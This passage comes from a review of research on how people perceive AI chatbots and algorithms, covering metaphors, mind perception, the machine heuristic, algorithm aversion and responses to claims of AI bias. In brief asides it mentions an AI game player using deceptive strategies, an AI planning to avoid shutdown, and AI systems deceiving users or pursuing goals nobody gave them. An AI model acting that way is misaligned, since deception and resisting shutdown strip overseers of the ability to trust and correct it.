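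The metaphor data end in August 2024, and chatbots have changed considerably since then. CNTI's interviews from October 2025 suggest that friendly descriptions remained common, at least among regular users. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs as Oracles* that people with warmer perceptions of AI tended to use it more as an "oracle", asking it for a judgement or decision on personal questions such as whether to quit a job. They also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chatbot histories, and found that these people underestimated how often they used AI this way. Interviews that rely on memory could therefore understate how much authority people give to AI. Neither study repeated the monthly metaphor question, so it is uncertain whether the increase in warmth continued.

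### Disagreement among professionals

People who work with AI also disagree about what it is. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is based on 57 interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts. Thirty of the interviews took place in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and 13 people took part both times. The researchers found the participants through AI events on LinkedIn, and many were managers, data scientists or researchers.

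One debate about AI concerns method, and contrasts AI that follows rules written by experts with AI that learns from data. Another, about mind, is over whether AI is a passive tool or something more like a coworker. A third, about morality, is mainly over whether to slow down AI development or speed it up.

One participant, given the name Sergio, said in 2023 that AI was "still a tool" and that calling it a coworker was mostly marketing. Raymond was willing to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity". Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, thought even very advanced AI would be fundamentally unlike a human. He doubted these systems had any overarching goal, and argued that people cannot imagine being something with no point of view.

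The professionals also disagreed about bias. Paul, who had served on an AI ethics committee, said, "There's no such thing as bias in an AI." He accepted that bad data could lead to biased results, but thought the AI was not responsible for them. Manish, a developer, objected to blaming the data and said that developers could not "blindly close our eyes" to what they put in.

Raymond thought a tool's lack of moral agency, which makes it seem safe, was dangerous because the tool would carry out a malicious person's orders. He wanted an AI smart enough to refuse. He did not see an AI without values of its own as neutral, because it would serve whoever controlled it.

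Most participants were men, and the last interviews took place in mid-2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Even so, people with technical knowledge can evidently still disagree about whether AI is a tool.

### Library, tool and friend

The comparisons of AI to a library, a tool and a friend are associated with different beliefs about its objectivity. These studies did not test whether a person's metaphor predicts their response to a warning about AI, so any claim about that effect is an inference.

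People who think of AI as a library mostly believe that it is accurate and impartial. A library holds books by authors who disagree, and it does not take sides between them. On this view, a wrong answer is like an outdated book, and a claim of bias makes sense only if someone chose the books badly. This makes the metaphor a useful starting point for explaining biased training data, which people also choose. But unlike a librarian handing over an existing book, a chatbot writes new text and can introduce errors or a slant that none of its sources contained.

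The tool comparison mainly expresses the belief that AI has no motives. One participant in the metaphor study wrote that AI is like a tool "because it depends on how you use it", and another chose a hammer, which can build or destroy. Someone who thinks this way can easily accept that an AI's output is wrong or slanted, and will probably blame the user or the manufacturer. They will find it harder to accept that an AI system deceived its users or pursued a goal nobody gave it, because tools don't do those things. The blog Making Science Public (2025) points out that tool metaphors also suggest control, since people can pick tools up and put them down. That suggestion fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than a programming agent that works alone overnight.

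People who call AI a friend usually don't mean that it is impartial, because friends take each other's side. They also attribute motives to it, usually good ones. They may find it easier to believe that a chatbot lied, since friends sometimes lie, but they may also be quick to excuse it. One American excused ChatGPT by crediting it with "the best of intentions". But the word "friend" does not always express trust. One participant described AI as a friend who helps when needed but doesn't "really care about you".

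Some people describe AI as both a reference work and a friend. One participant compared it to "having an encyclopedia friend". A person who thinks of AI this way may expect it to be both impartial and loyal, but it can't be both when the facts contradict the user.

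## The belief that AI reasons and does not feel

Some participants in the metaphor study compared AI to a genius friend or a human brain and added that it has little or no emotion. Psychologists study such beliefs as part of mind perception, which is how people attribute mental capacities.

### Agency and experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked one question, such as which of two characters was better able to feel pain, and 18 of the questions concerned mental capacities. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together.

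The capacities formed two groups. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. People held characters with more agency more responsible, judging that they deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82). They were more protective of characters with a greater capacity for experience, which they found more painful to harm (0.85).

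This scheme counts desire as experience and planning as agency, so a person could accept that a machine plans but deny that it wants anything. They might then dismiss a report that an AI system "wanted" to avoid being shut down, even though planning to avoid shutdown would be enough to cause trouble. Recognising emotions also counts as agency, so people can believe a chatbot notices their sadness without believing it ever feels sad.

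In an earlier study described by Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, people rated the robot Kismet's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, but rated its experience about the same as a dead woman's. In their own study, Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US adults to rate the agency and experience of 14 AI systems and 12 other things from 0 to 100. The agency questions were about making plans, working towards goals and self-control, and the experience questions were about pain and pleasure.

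The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency, compared with 94 for an adult human and 4 for a rock. They scored between 5 and 17 for experience, with a robotic puppy scoring highest. ChatGPT's experience score was not significantly different from a rock's. Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy and was described as able to use "deceptive strategies", scored highest for agency. People can evidently attribute some planning but almost no feeling to a system they know to be deceptive.

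Ladak and colleagues also asked how morally wrong it would be for each system to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible. The scores ranged from 23 for a robot vacuum cleaner to 55 for a self-driving Tesla. These were higher than the same systems' scores for agency or experience. People assigned more moral responsibility to AI systems that seemed more able to feel, even after the researchers accounted for agency. Seeing AI as unfeeling may therefore lead people to blame it less, but the study did not test whether one causes the other.

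How an AI is described can change both kinds of rating. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants. They described an AI as autonomous, as sentient (able to sense and feel), as both or as neither. Calling it sentient did more to make people see it as having a mind, but calling it autonomous made it seem more threatening. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting a language model as a companion also changes which mental capacities people attribute to it.

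How people treat a machine can differ from what they say about its mind. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites research in which people defaulted to explaining machines' behaviour by attributing mental capacities to them, especially under high mental load. The user who thanked a chatbot but insisted that "AI don't got feelings" may be an example.

### How likely people think it is that AI feels

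The ratings of AI that were close to a rock's are averages, and some people think AI feels. In an earlier national survey that Ladak and colleagues cite, 10% of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed at least one existing AI was.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from a first-person perspective, and asked for probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. The table shows the median answers.

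| Probability that an AI system has subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The public's median of 5% for 2024 means that half gave a probability of 5% or less. The mean was 16% because a minority gave high probabilities. The public also gave a higher median probability than the researchers that AI would never have experience, at 25% compared with 10%. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, so those interested in surveys about AI may be over-represented.

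Most of the public (59%) agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. This is hard to reconcile with experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, in which describing an AI as sentient had inconsistent effects on how threatening AI seemed. One possible explanation is that people assume a feeling machine would also act independently. In the same experiments, describing an AI as sentient made it seem more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the effect of describing an AI as autonomous on how sentient it seemed.

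### Deciding by reason or by feeling

Believing that a machine has little capacity for experience is different from believing that it decides rationally. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026), in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, tested the second belief in three preregistered studies.

In one study, 100 people rated whether a decision-maker's choices are based largely on feeling or reason, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). Half rated AI and half rated a typical person. AI scored 8.35 on average and the person scored 4.33, close to the midpoint of 5. Participants therefore saw people as mixing reason and feeling, and AI as relying almost entirely on reason.

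The scale forced participants to choose between reason and feeling, although a decision can involve plenty of both. In another study, 101 people instead gave AI and a typical person two ratings each, one for how much they rely on rational arguments and one for how much they rely on emotional ones. The researchers subtracted the reason rating from the feeling rating to get an index from −8 (all reason) to 8 (all feeling). AI averaged −5.78 and the person 1.68, so the contrast did not depend on the forced choice.

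These differences are very large, but several of the paper's effect sizes are wrong because it reports the standard deviation in place of Cohen's d, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. Dividing correctly gives the following distances from the midpoint or from zero.

| Study | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One scale from feeling to reason | 3.9 towards reason | 0.45 towards feeling |
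| Separate ratings | 2.7 towards reason | 0.69 towards feeling |

In the study with separate ratings, the direct comparison between AI and the person has an effect size (d) of 2.2, not the 3.3 printed. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

A score of 8.35 for reason is compatible with the low agency scores that Ladak and colleagues found, because the questions differ. Saying that AI decides by reason describes how it decides and does not imply that it understands much. Similarly, people can think that a pocket calculator works purely by logic and still deny that it can plan or control itself.

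### An unfair offer from a machine

Vijayakumar and colleagues then used the ultimatum game to test whether the belief affects behaviour. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide $1, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Many people reject offers they consider unfair, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

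All the participants were responders. The researchers told some that the proposer was another participant and others that it was a recently developed AI. Everyone received the same offer, $0.10 for themselves and $0.90 for the proposer, and those who accepted would get the money as a real bonus. Of the 626 people analyzed, 49.2% of those facing a supposed AI accepted (153 of 311), compared with 37.5% of those facing a supposed human (118 of 315). The difference is 11.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

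After deciding, participants rated how far the proposer had relied on reason and on feeling. On the same index as before, the AI averaged −1.27 and the human averaged 1.48. The corrected effect sizes are 0.28 towards reason for the AI and 0.35 towards feeling for the human. The effect for the human is only somewhat smaller than in the earlier studies, but the effect for the AI is far smaller. People may hold a strong belief about AI in general but apply it only weakly to a particular AI that has just made them a low offer.

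The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether the belief could explain the difference in acceptance. They estimated how much the AI label changed the belief and how strongly the belief was associated with acceptance among people who saw the same label, then multiplied the two. The result was 0.17 in log-odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.24. Because the AI was coded as +1 and the human as −1, the difference between them is twice that figure, which corresponds to odds of acceptance about 1.4 times as high for the AI as for the human. The actual odds were 1.6 times as high. Vijayakumar and colleagues report that the belief accounted for the full relationship, but this rough comparison suggests that it accounted for only most of it.

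Even that depends on whether the belief came before the choice. The experiment randomly assigned the label but not the belief, which participants reported after they had accepted or rejected the offer. Someone who took the ten cents may have decided afterwards that the proposer was being rational, because this made accepting seem sensible. Measuring the belief several days before the game would rule this out.

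Participants may also have expected less of a machine morally. A person who keeps 90 cents seems greedy, and rejecting the offer punishes the greed. If a machine can't be greedy, that reason for rejecting the offer disappears. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book that draws on dozens of experiments in the United States, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This would fit with a weaker wish to punish the AI. So would the outrage deficit, which is people's weaker moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

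Another possibility is that people become more calculating with any opponent they expect to be calculating. Vijayakumar and colleagues suggest testing this by describing a human proposer as highly intelligent or incapable of emotion. If acceptance rose as much as it did with the AI, the cause would be the expected style of reasoning rather than the fact that the proposer is a machine. Rejecting the offer is also not necessarily emotional, since a person may calmly give up ten cents to uphold a norm of fairness.

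The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people accept an unfair offer more often from an AI, and weaker evidence that they do so because they think AI is rational. Whatever the reason, people may be less likely to resist unfair treatment when a machine is responsible, which matters for claims of bias.

### Why lack of feeling suggests both fairness and unfitness

People who imagine AI as a judge without feelings can think it fairer than a human and still not want it to decide. Such a judge would have no friends to favour or enemies to punish, and flattery would not work on it. But it would also feel no pity for a frightened defendant and might not understand why a victim's suffering matters.

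*Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022) reports four studies with 3,121 participants, who saw decisions by algorithms as less biased than decisions by humans, but also as less trustworthy and less satisfying. Demirdag argues that the emotion people see in a human decision-maker adds more to their satisfaction than the human's bias takes away. Handling data and buying material goods were exceptions, because emotion matters little in those tasks. A report that an algorithm is biased could therefore be especially damaging, because it would remove the algorithm's main advantage while people still objected to its lack of emotion.

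People may also think machines reason rigidly. *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates* (English, Denison and Friedman, 2022) describes asking people to predict the verdict when a bus company stood trial over the death of a woman's dog. The evidence was either a witness who was right 85% of the time or the fact that the company ran 85% of the buses in the area. In one experiment, participants rated the chance of a conviction at 5.30 out of 7 for a computer judge, 4.61 for a human judge and 4.36 when they imagined judging the case themselves.

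In a later experiment about a taxi company, people also expected the computer to be more likely than a human to reward a good deed on limited evidence, although the difference was larger for punishment. They expected a human judge to give more weight to a witness than to a general statistic, but expected the computer to weigh the two equally. English and colleagues did not find this second difference in their first four experiments, and they attributed the discrepancy to the cartoon images used there. People who expect a machine to be logical may therefore expect it to miss what a statistic means in a particular case.

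### Moral decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on decisions about life, death and freedom, with online participants in the United States and Canada. In the first six, participants read about either a human or a computer making a decision and rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
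| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Drone strike, averaged over a failure and a success | 3.53 | 1.90 |

Participants still objected to machines making the decision when they knew it had turned out well, so their objection was not only that machines would make worse decisions. A computer whose decision saved the child was rated about the same as a doctor whose decision led to the child's death, although these ratings come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions.

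Participants also rated how well each decision-maker could think (agency) and feel (experience). In the parole study, the computer scored 1.20 out of 5 for experience and the human committee scored 3.70. The gap in agency was smaller, at 2.73 against 3.88. Mediation analyses linked both gaps to participants judging machine decisions less permissible. The exception was the study where the child recovered, in which only agency had a clear effect. People therefore seem to object partly because they believe machines can't fully think, and not only because they believe machines can't feel.

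Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion by making the machine seem more able to feel. Some participants heard the medical computer say in an expressive voice that it had emotions, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. Ratings of its ability to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility ratings hardly changed (2.29 and 2.43). This weakens the case that lack of feeling causes the aversion. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that feels also unsettles people, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

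Schenk's Swiss students, by contrast, found an AI judge more acceptable if it could empathise. Schenk asked them to suppose that the AI had empathy, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants had to be convinced by a recording, and a rating of 1.95 out of 5 suggests that most were not. People might find an AI judge more acceptable if they believed it had empathy, but a warm voice may not be enough to convince them.

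People were more willing to accept the computer as an adviser. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice. When participants compared the computer and the doctor directly, 7% chose the computer if both had a 75% success rate, and 72% did if the computer's rate was 95%. When participants rated only one decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference.

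These studies did not include non-moral decisions for comparison, so the aversion may not be specific to morality. They also used imaginary computers and predate ChatGPT, but later surveys suggest that similar views persist. In the 2024 survey of beliefs about AI experience, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge or therapist, whereas most AI researchers did not. Most participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2026 survey ruled out letting AI set criminal sentences, even if it were more accurate than humans.

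### Objective and subjective tasks

Trust in algorithms also varies across everyday tasks. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts and subjective if it depends on opinion or intuition. People thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

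In one experiment with real advertisements for financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. A click shows interest, not necessarily trust, but it is a record of what people did rather than of opinions they gave a researcher.

How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. In one experiment in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice attracted more clicks when it claimed that studies had shown "objective, quantifiable data" to be the best way to choose a partner. The claim did not make the algorithm less biased or more accurate. Similarly, people might trust a chatbot more on a political dispute if they think the dispute has a purely factual answer, though the experiments didn't test politics.

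Castelo and colleagues also changed how people saw an algorithm. Participants predicted a stock index and could rely on the algorithm's forecast. Their reliance on it averaged 0.22 when they read that share prices depend on feelings and intuition, and 0.41 when they read that prices depend on numerical indicators. When participants had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the averages were 0.36 and 0.40, and how the task was described no longer made a significant difference.

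This seems to conflict with the failure of Bigman and Gray's emotional computer, but the two studies differed. Castelo and colleagues told people that algorithms could understand emotions, which Gray and colleagues class as a form of agency, while Bigman and Gray's computer claimed to feel them. People may find it easier to believe that a machine understands emotions. Forecasting share prices is also less serious than making a decision about a child's surgery.

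Newer evidence suggests that people do not always prefer humans to algorithms on subjective questions. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. But they were judging answers they had already been given, whereas the people who saw Castelo and colleagues' advertisements had to choose where to seek advice.

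Chatbot users also ask for advice on very subjective matters, including the personal questions studied in *LLMs as Oracles*. They may now consider such questions suitable for a machine, or they may just find a chatbot easier to reach than a friend.

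## How a machine label changes the judgement of information

In the advertising experiments by Castelo and colleagues, people decided whether to click on an offer of advice from a human or an algorithm. Communication researchers have studied a related question by giving everyone the same text and changing only whether it is labelled as written by a human or a machine. If they assign the labels at random, any difference in how readers judge the text is probably due to the label.

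### From a machine cue to a judgement

Much of this research tests the machine heuristic, which S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, proposed in 2008 as part of his MAIN model. The model is named after four features of digital media (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability). According to *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (Wischnewski and Krämer, 2022), it assumes that people rely on rules of thumb because they find far more information online than they can check.

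The heuristic has three steps. First, a reader notices a cue that the source is a machine, such as a byline naming an algorithm. Second, the cue brings to mind a rule the reader already holds, which Sundar worded as "if a machine chose the story, then it must be objective". Third, the reader applies the rule and judges the text more favourably than if a person had been the source. The label doesn't have this effect if the reader misses the cue, doesn't hold the rule, or cares more about something else.

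Sundar's wording refers to story selection because the idea grew out of a 2001 experiment on how news is selected. Waddell (2025) recounts in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization* that participants thought stories supposedly selected by a computer were of higher quality than those supposedly selected by human editors, but not more credible. Later researchers applied the heuristic to articles that a machine had supposedly written. This is a bigger claim, since a writer has many more chances to introduce a slant.

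Sundar now describes the heuristic more broadly. He told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2026) that people think of machines as objective, accurate, unbiased, secure and unable to gossip. The belief about gossip is relevant to an experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, in which 160 people used either a human or a machine chat agent to find a plane ticket and were then asked for their credit card number. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, people who believed in the heuristic were more willing to give the number to the machine, while the type of agent made no difference to people who didn't. Sundar warned that the people running a machine may intend to misuse card numbers even if the machine itself has no such intention.

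### What the machine heuristic scale measures

Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person holds the belief. They wrote statements based on their definition of the heuristic and on an open-ended survey of 270 people, then asked 448 people to rate the statements and ran a factor analysis on the ratings. A third survey, of 411 people, confirmed the result. The final questionnaire has seven items.

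The researchers also identified six groups of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Unlike the seven items, which all measure the same thing and should therefore get similar answers, the groups are separate parts of an overall score, so a person can score high on one and low on another.

"Fair" is therefore only one part of the belief, and two other parts, "rigid" and "superfluous", are not compliments. The scale measures how far people assume that machines perform better than humans. Someone could assume this because machines seem fast and expert, without thinking they are impartial, so a high score is weak evidence that a person thinks AI has no political slant.

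News experiments have mostly used shorter questionnaires that ask more directly about neutrality. Wischnewski and Krämer asked whether a job done by a machine is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate, and the average answer was 3.79 on a scale from 1 to 7. Waddell asked only whether a story written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias, and the average was 2.89 on the same scale. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant did not believe that machines are objective. This fits the surveys in which most Americans doubted that AI makes unbiased decisions.

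### News with an algorithm's byline

Wischnewski and Krämer had 477 people read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in German, a divisive topic in Germany. The byline named either a journalist or a news algorithm, although a person had written both versions. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was on a scale from 1 to 7. The main analysis covered the 394 who had an opinion on the topic.

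On average, the byline made almost no difference to trust, but it did matter for people with strong views about whether machines are objective. With each point of belief in machine objectivity, trust rose by about 0.32 points if the article was attributed to an algorithm, but by only 0.10 if it was attributed to a journalist. The published coefficients imply that someone at the bottom of the belief scale would trust the journalist's article about 0.7 points more, while someone at the top would trust the algorithm's about 0.6 points more. Someone with a score of about 4.3 would trust both equally.

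Wischnewski and Krämer also conclude that, after accounting for this belief, readers trusted the human author more. This misreads the statistics. They base the conclusion on a gap of 0.95 points, which is the estimate for someone with a belief score of 0, but the scale starts at 1. For someone with the average score, the estimated gap in the same model is about 0.1 points.

Agreement with the article affected readers' ratings far more than the byline did. Readers rated an article they agreed with about 1.4 points higher than one they disagreed with if they thought a journalist had written it, and about 0.7 points higher if they thought an algorithm had. The algorithm's byline mainly lowered trust in articles readers agreed with, and did not significantly raise trust in articles they disagreed with. If this result holds more widely, attributing a message to a machine will do little to persuade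 people who disagree with it.

Waddell tested whether the topic explains why earlier studies disagreed. Readers have little reason to suspect a temperature report of bias, so a machine byline might help only when the topic divides people. In July 2023, Waddell had 820 Americans read a story about the weather or the stock market. Some versions gave only the data, while others added that the temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies deserved credit for the market's gains. The byline named either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter".

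The divisive claims did not significantly change the byline's effect, even among people with strong views on the issue. Ratings of the story's bias were also nearly the same for the algorithm (3.11 out of 7) and the reporter (3.22). Only two of the eleven ratings differed significantly, with the story seeming more authentic and more trustworthy under the reporter's byline. With eleven comparisons, one small difference could easily be due to chance, but the difference in authenticity was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

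Many participants didn't notice the byline. Half of them had to look at instructions naming the type of author before they read the story, and about 98% of this group later remembered the type correctly. No more than 53% of the others did. The human author's small advantage in overall credibility appeared only among people who had received the instructions. A study may therefore find no effect of a byline only because readers overlooked it.

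In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The type of profile again had no significant effect across the whole sample. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the content as more objective, accurate and credible, and less biased. A difference between the two profiles appeared only among strong endorsers, in an analysis that the researchers added after seeing the main results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

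In the political news experiment in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, participants thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones, but they viewed the humans more positively and trusted them more. The survey answers about AI in hiring followed a similar pattern.

### Does the belief cause the trust?

In these experiments, the label mainly affects people who already believe that machines are objective. As in the ultimatum game, researchers randomly assigned only the labels, so the belief may not cause these people's trust.

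Some people rate almost everything highly. They would agree that machines are objective and also call a tweet credible, whoever posted it. This habit could explain much of the correlation that Jung and colleagues found in the full sample. It explains less of Wischnewski and Krämer's result, because it should raise ratings of a journalist and an algorithm by about the same amount.

Another possible cause is distrust of people. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of automated content moderation, found that users who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines. Someone who thinks journalists are dishonest might endorse the heuristic and also prefer an algorithm's article because no journalist wrote it. Convincing this person that algorithms can be slanted might not improve their opinion of journalists.

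The trust may also have led to the belief. Wischnewski and Krämer measured the belief after people had read the article, so readers impressed by the algorithm's supposed work may have come to think more highly of machines.

A better test would change the belief itself. Researchers could randomly assign people to read evidence that algorithms are impartial or evidence that they are biased, then show everyone an article with a random byline. If the first group responded more favourably to the algorithm's byline, the belief would be at least part of the cause. Wischnewski and Krämer recommend such experiments.

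### Fact-checks and chatbots

A machine label can bring to mind the belief that AI is objective without making people think better of the content. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) showed 480 people fact-checks attributed to a human, an AI, or the two working together. The AI fact-checks evoked the machine heuristic more strongly than the human ones, but people thought they were of lower quality. Attributing the fact-checks to a human and an AI working together raised their perceived quality.

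One explanation is that people also hold a negative heuristic about machines, that algorithms lack human judgement. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, asked 291 US adults about posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had flagged. Trust depended on both this heuristic and the positive one that algorithms are more objective and precise than people. The negative heuristic came to mind more often when the fact-check relied on evidence contradicting the post than when it pointed to suspicious wording. People seem to think that judgement is needed to weigh evidence but not to spot suspicious wording.

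Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally overall, and Liao said in Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that the two beliefs can cancel each other out. Comparing only average trust would miss this. This cancelling out could also explain why similar experiments have reached different results, since a small change in the task may strengthen one belief more than the other.

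Chatbots have not gained much from the heuristic either. In February 2024, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *AI talking science*) had 1,059 people in Germany read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a chatbot or a scientist. Participants thought the scientist was more objective, although the researchers had expected the opposite because a scientist might have personal opinions or interests. Participants also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the chatbot) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96).

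The choice of human matters in these comparisons. Greussing and colleagues compared the chatbot with a professor on an uncontroversial topic, and a partisan columnist might have done worse than the professor. An experiment with 1,502 Americans, described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, used a registered nurse. Neither result shows whether people would prefer a chatbot to a source they already consider biased.

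Greussing and colleagues also found that a chat that appeared gradually, with typing indicators, seemed more objective than a block of text, for both the chatbot and the scientist. They had expected the opposite, because a gradual chat looks more human. They suggest that a quick reply may seem honest because it leaves less time to craft something misleading. In their earlier experiment with 508 people, a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality had no significant effect on trust or credibility, and 55% of participants failed a question checking whether they remembered the information about sources.

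Other labels have had effects that the machine heuristic doesn't predict. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that people trusted comments labelled as human more than comments labelled as AI, and that frequent AI users did not seem to be any less swayed by the labels. Lin and Zhang had 433 people read true and false texts about science. An AI label lowered the credibility of the true texts and raised that of the false ones, which made it harder for readers to tell them apart. Perhaps readers who saw the label paid less attention to the text, which would bring the two ratings closer together.

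A chatbot's arguments may matter more than whether people think it is a machine. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and other dubious ideas, whether they thought it was a machine or a person. This suggests that they didn't need to see the chatbot as an objective machine to find its arguments convincing.

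### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Two well-known papers, both cited in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), seem to contradict each other. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement.

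The same person can favour a machine's judgement at first and reject it later. Suppose a program's sales forecasts are wrong one time in ten and an expert's are wrong one time in five. A manager who has never seen the program fail may choose it because she expects a machine to be accurate. After seeing it make a large error, she may switch to the expert, which doubles her error rate.

The machine heuristic may explain why one mistake could matter so much. People who expect a machine to be error-free will be more surprised by its mistake than by a human expert's, because they don't expect the expert to be perfect. They may also assume that a machine follows a fixed procedure and will repeat the mistake. Even so, CNTI's interviews suggest that people may still believe a machine is impartial after it makes an error. The chatbot users in those interviews could also correct a mistake and ask again,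 which the manager cannot do with a forecast.

Differences between tasks explain more of the conflict. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Co-author Jackson Lu said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human. Forecasting sales meets both conditions, but many people see a need for personal treatment in hiring, which fits their worry that AI would miss an applicant's potential.

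According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study and how much the task called for a personal approach. The analysis can therefore show which kinds of tasks are associated with aversion to AI, but not what each participant was thinking. It also does not treat impartiality as a separate condition.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that, on average across tasks, people are slightly averse to AI, with an effect size of −0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve, this puts the average rating of AI at about the 42nd percentile of ratings for the alternative. They argue that this resistance changes quickly and often depends on how researchers study it. The experiments by Waddell and by Greussing and colleagues used data from 2023 and early 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots, so the effects of an AI label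 may have changed.

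## How people react to claims that AI is biased

In most experiments on machine labels, participants have no reason to think that the machine has done anything wrong, but a claim of bias gives people one. Their reaction then depends on whether they think an unequal outcome is bias and, if so, how much blame they think anyone deserves for it. For example, if a newspaper reports that a bank's software rejects 60% of loan applicants from one ethnic group and 30% from another, one reader may assume that the groups differ in income and that the software is fair. Another may accept that the software is biased but feel little anger because nobody seems to have meant any harm.

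### Seeing an unequal outcome as bias

In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a gender or racial disparity when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a human had. They attribute this to people's assumption that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone and ignores what makes each person different. Members of stigmatised groups also saw less bias in an algorithm's decisions than in a human's.

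Amazon abandoned a program for screening job applications because it was biased against women. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It applied this rule to every résumé, but this uniform treatment did not make the program fair, because the rule hardly ever affected men.

Someone who trusts the rules needs another explanation for an unequal outcome, and may conclude that one group is less able. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that seeing less bias led people to endorse such stereotypes and made them less willing to act against possible discrimination. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, did not find this effect on stereotypes. Their participants read that either an algorithm or a person had given low ratings to women applying for software jobs. Participants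 in both conditions mostly rejected the statement that men are statistically better at maths, rating their agreement at 20 out of 100 on average. This result rests on a single statement about one stereotype, so it does not settle the question.

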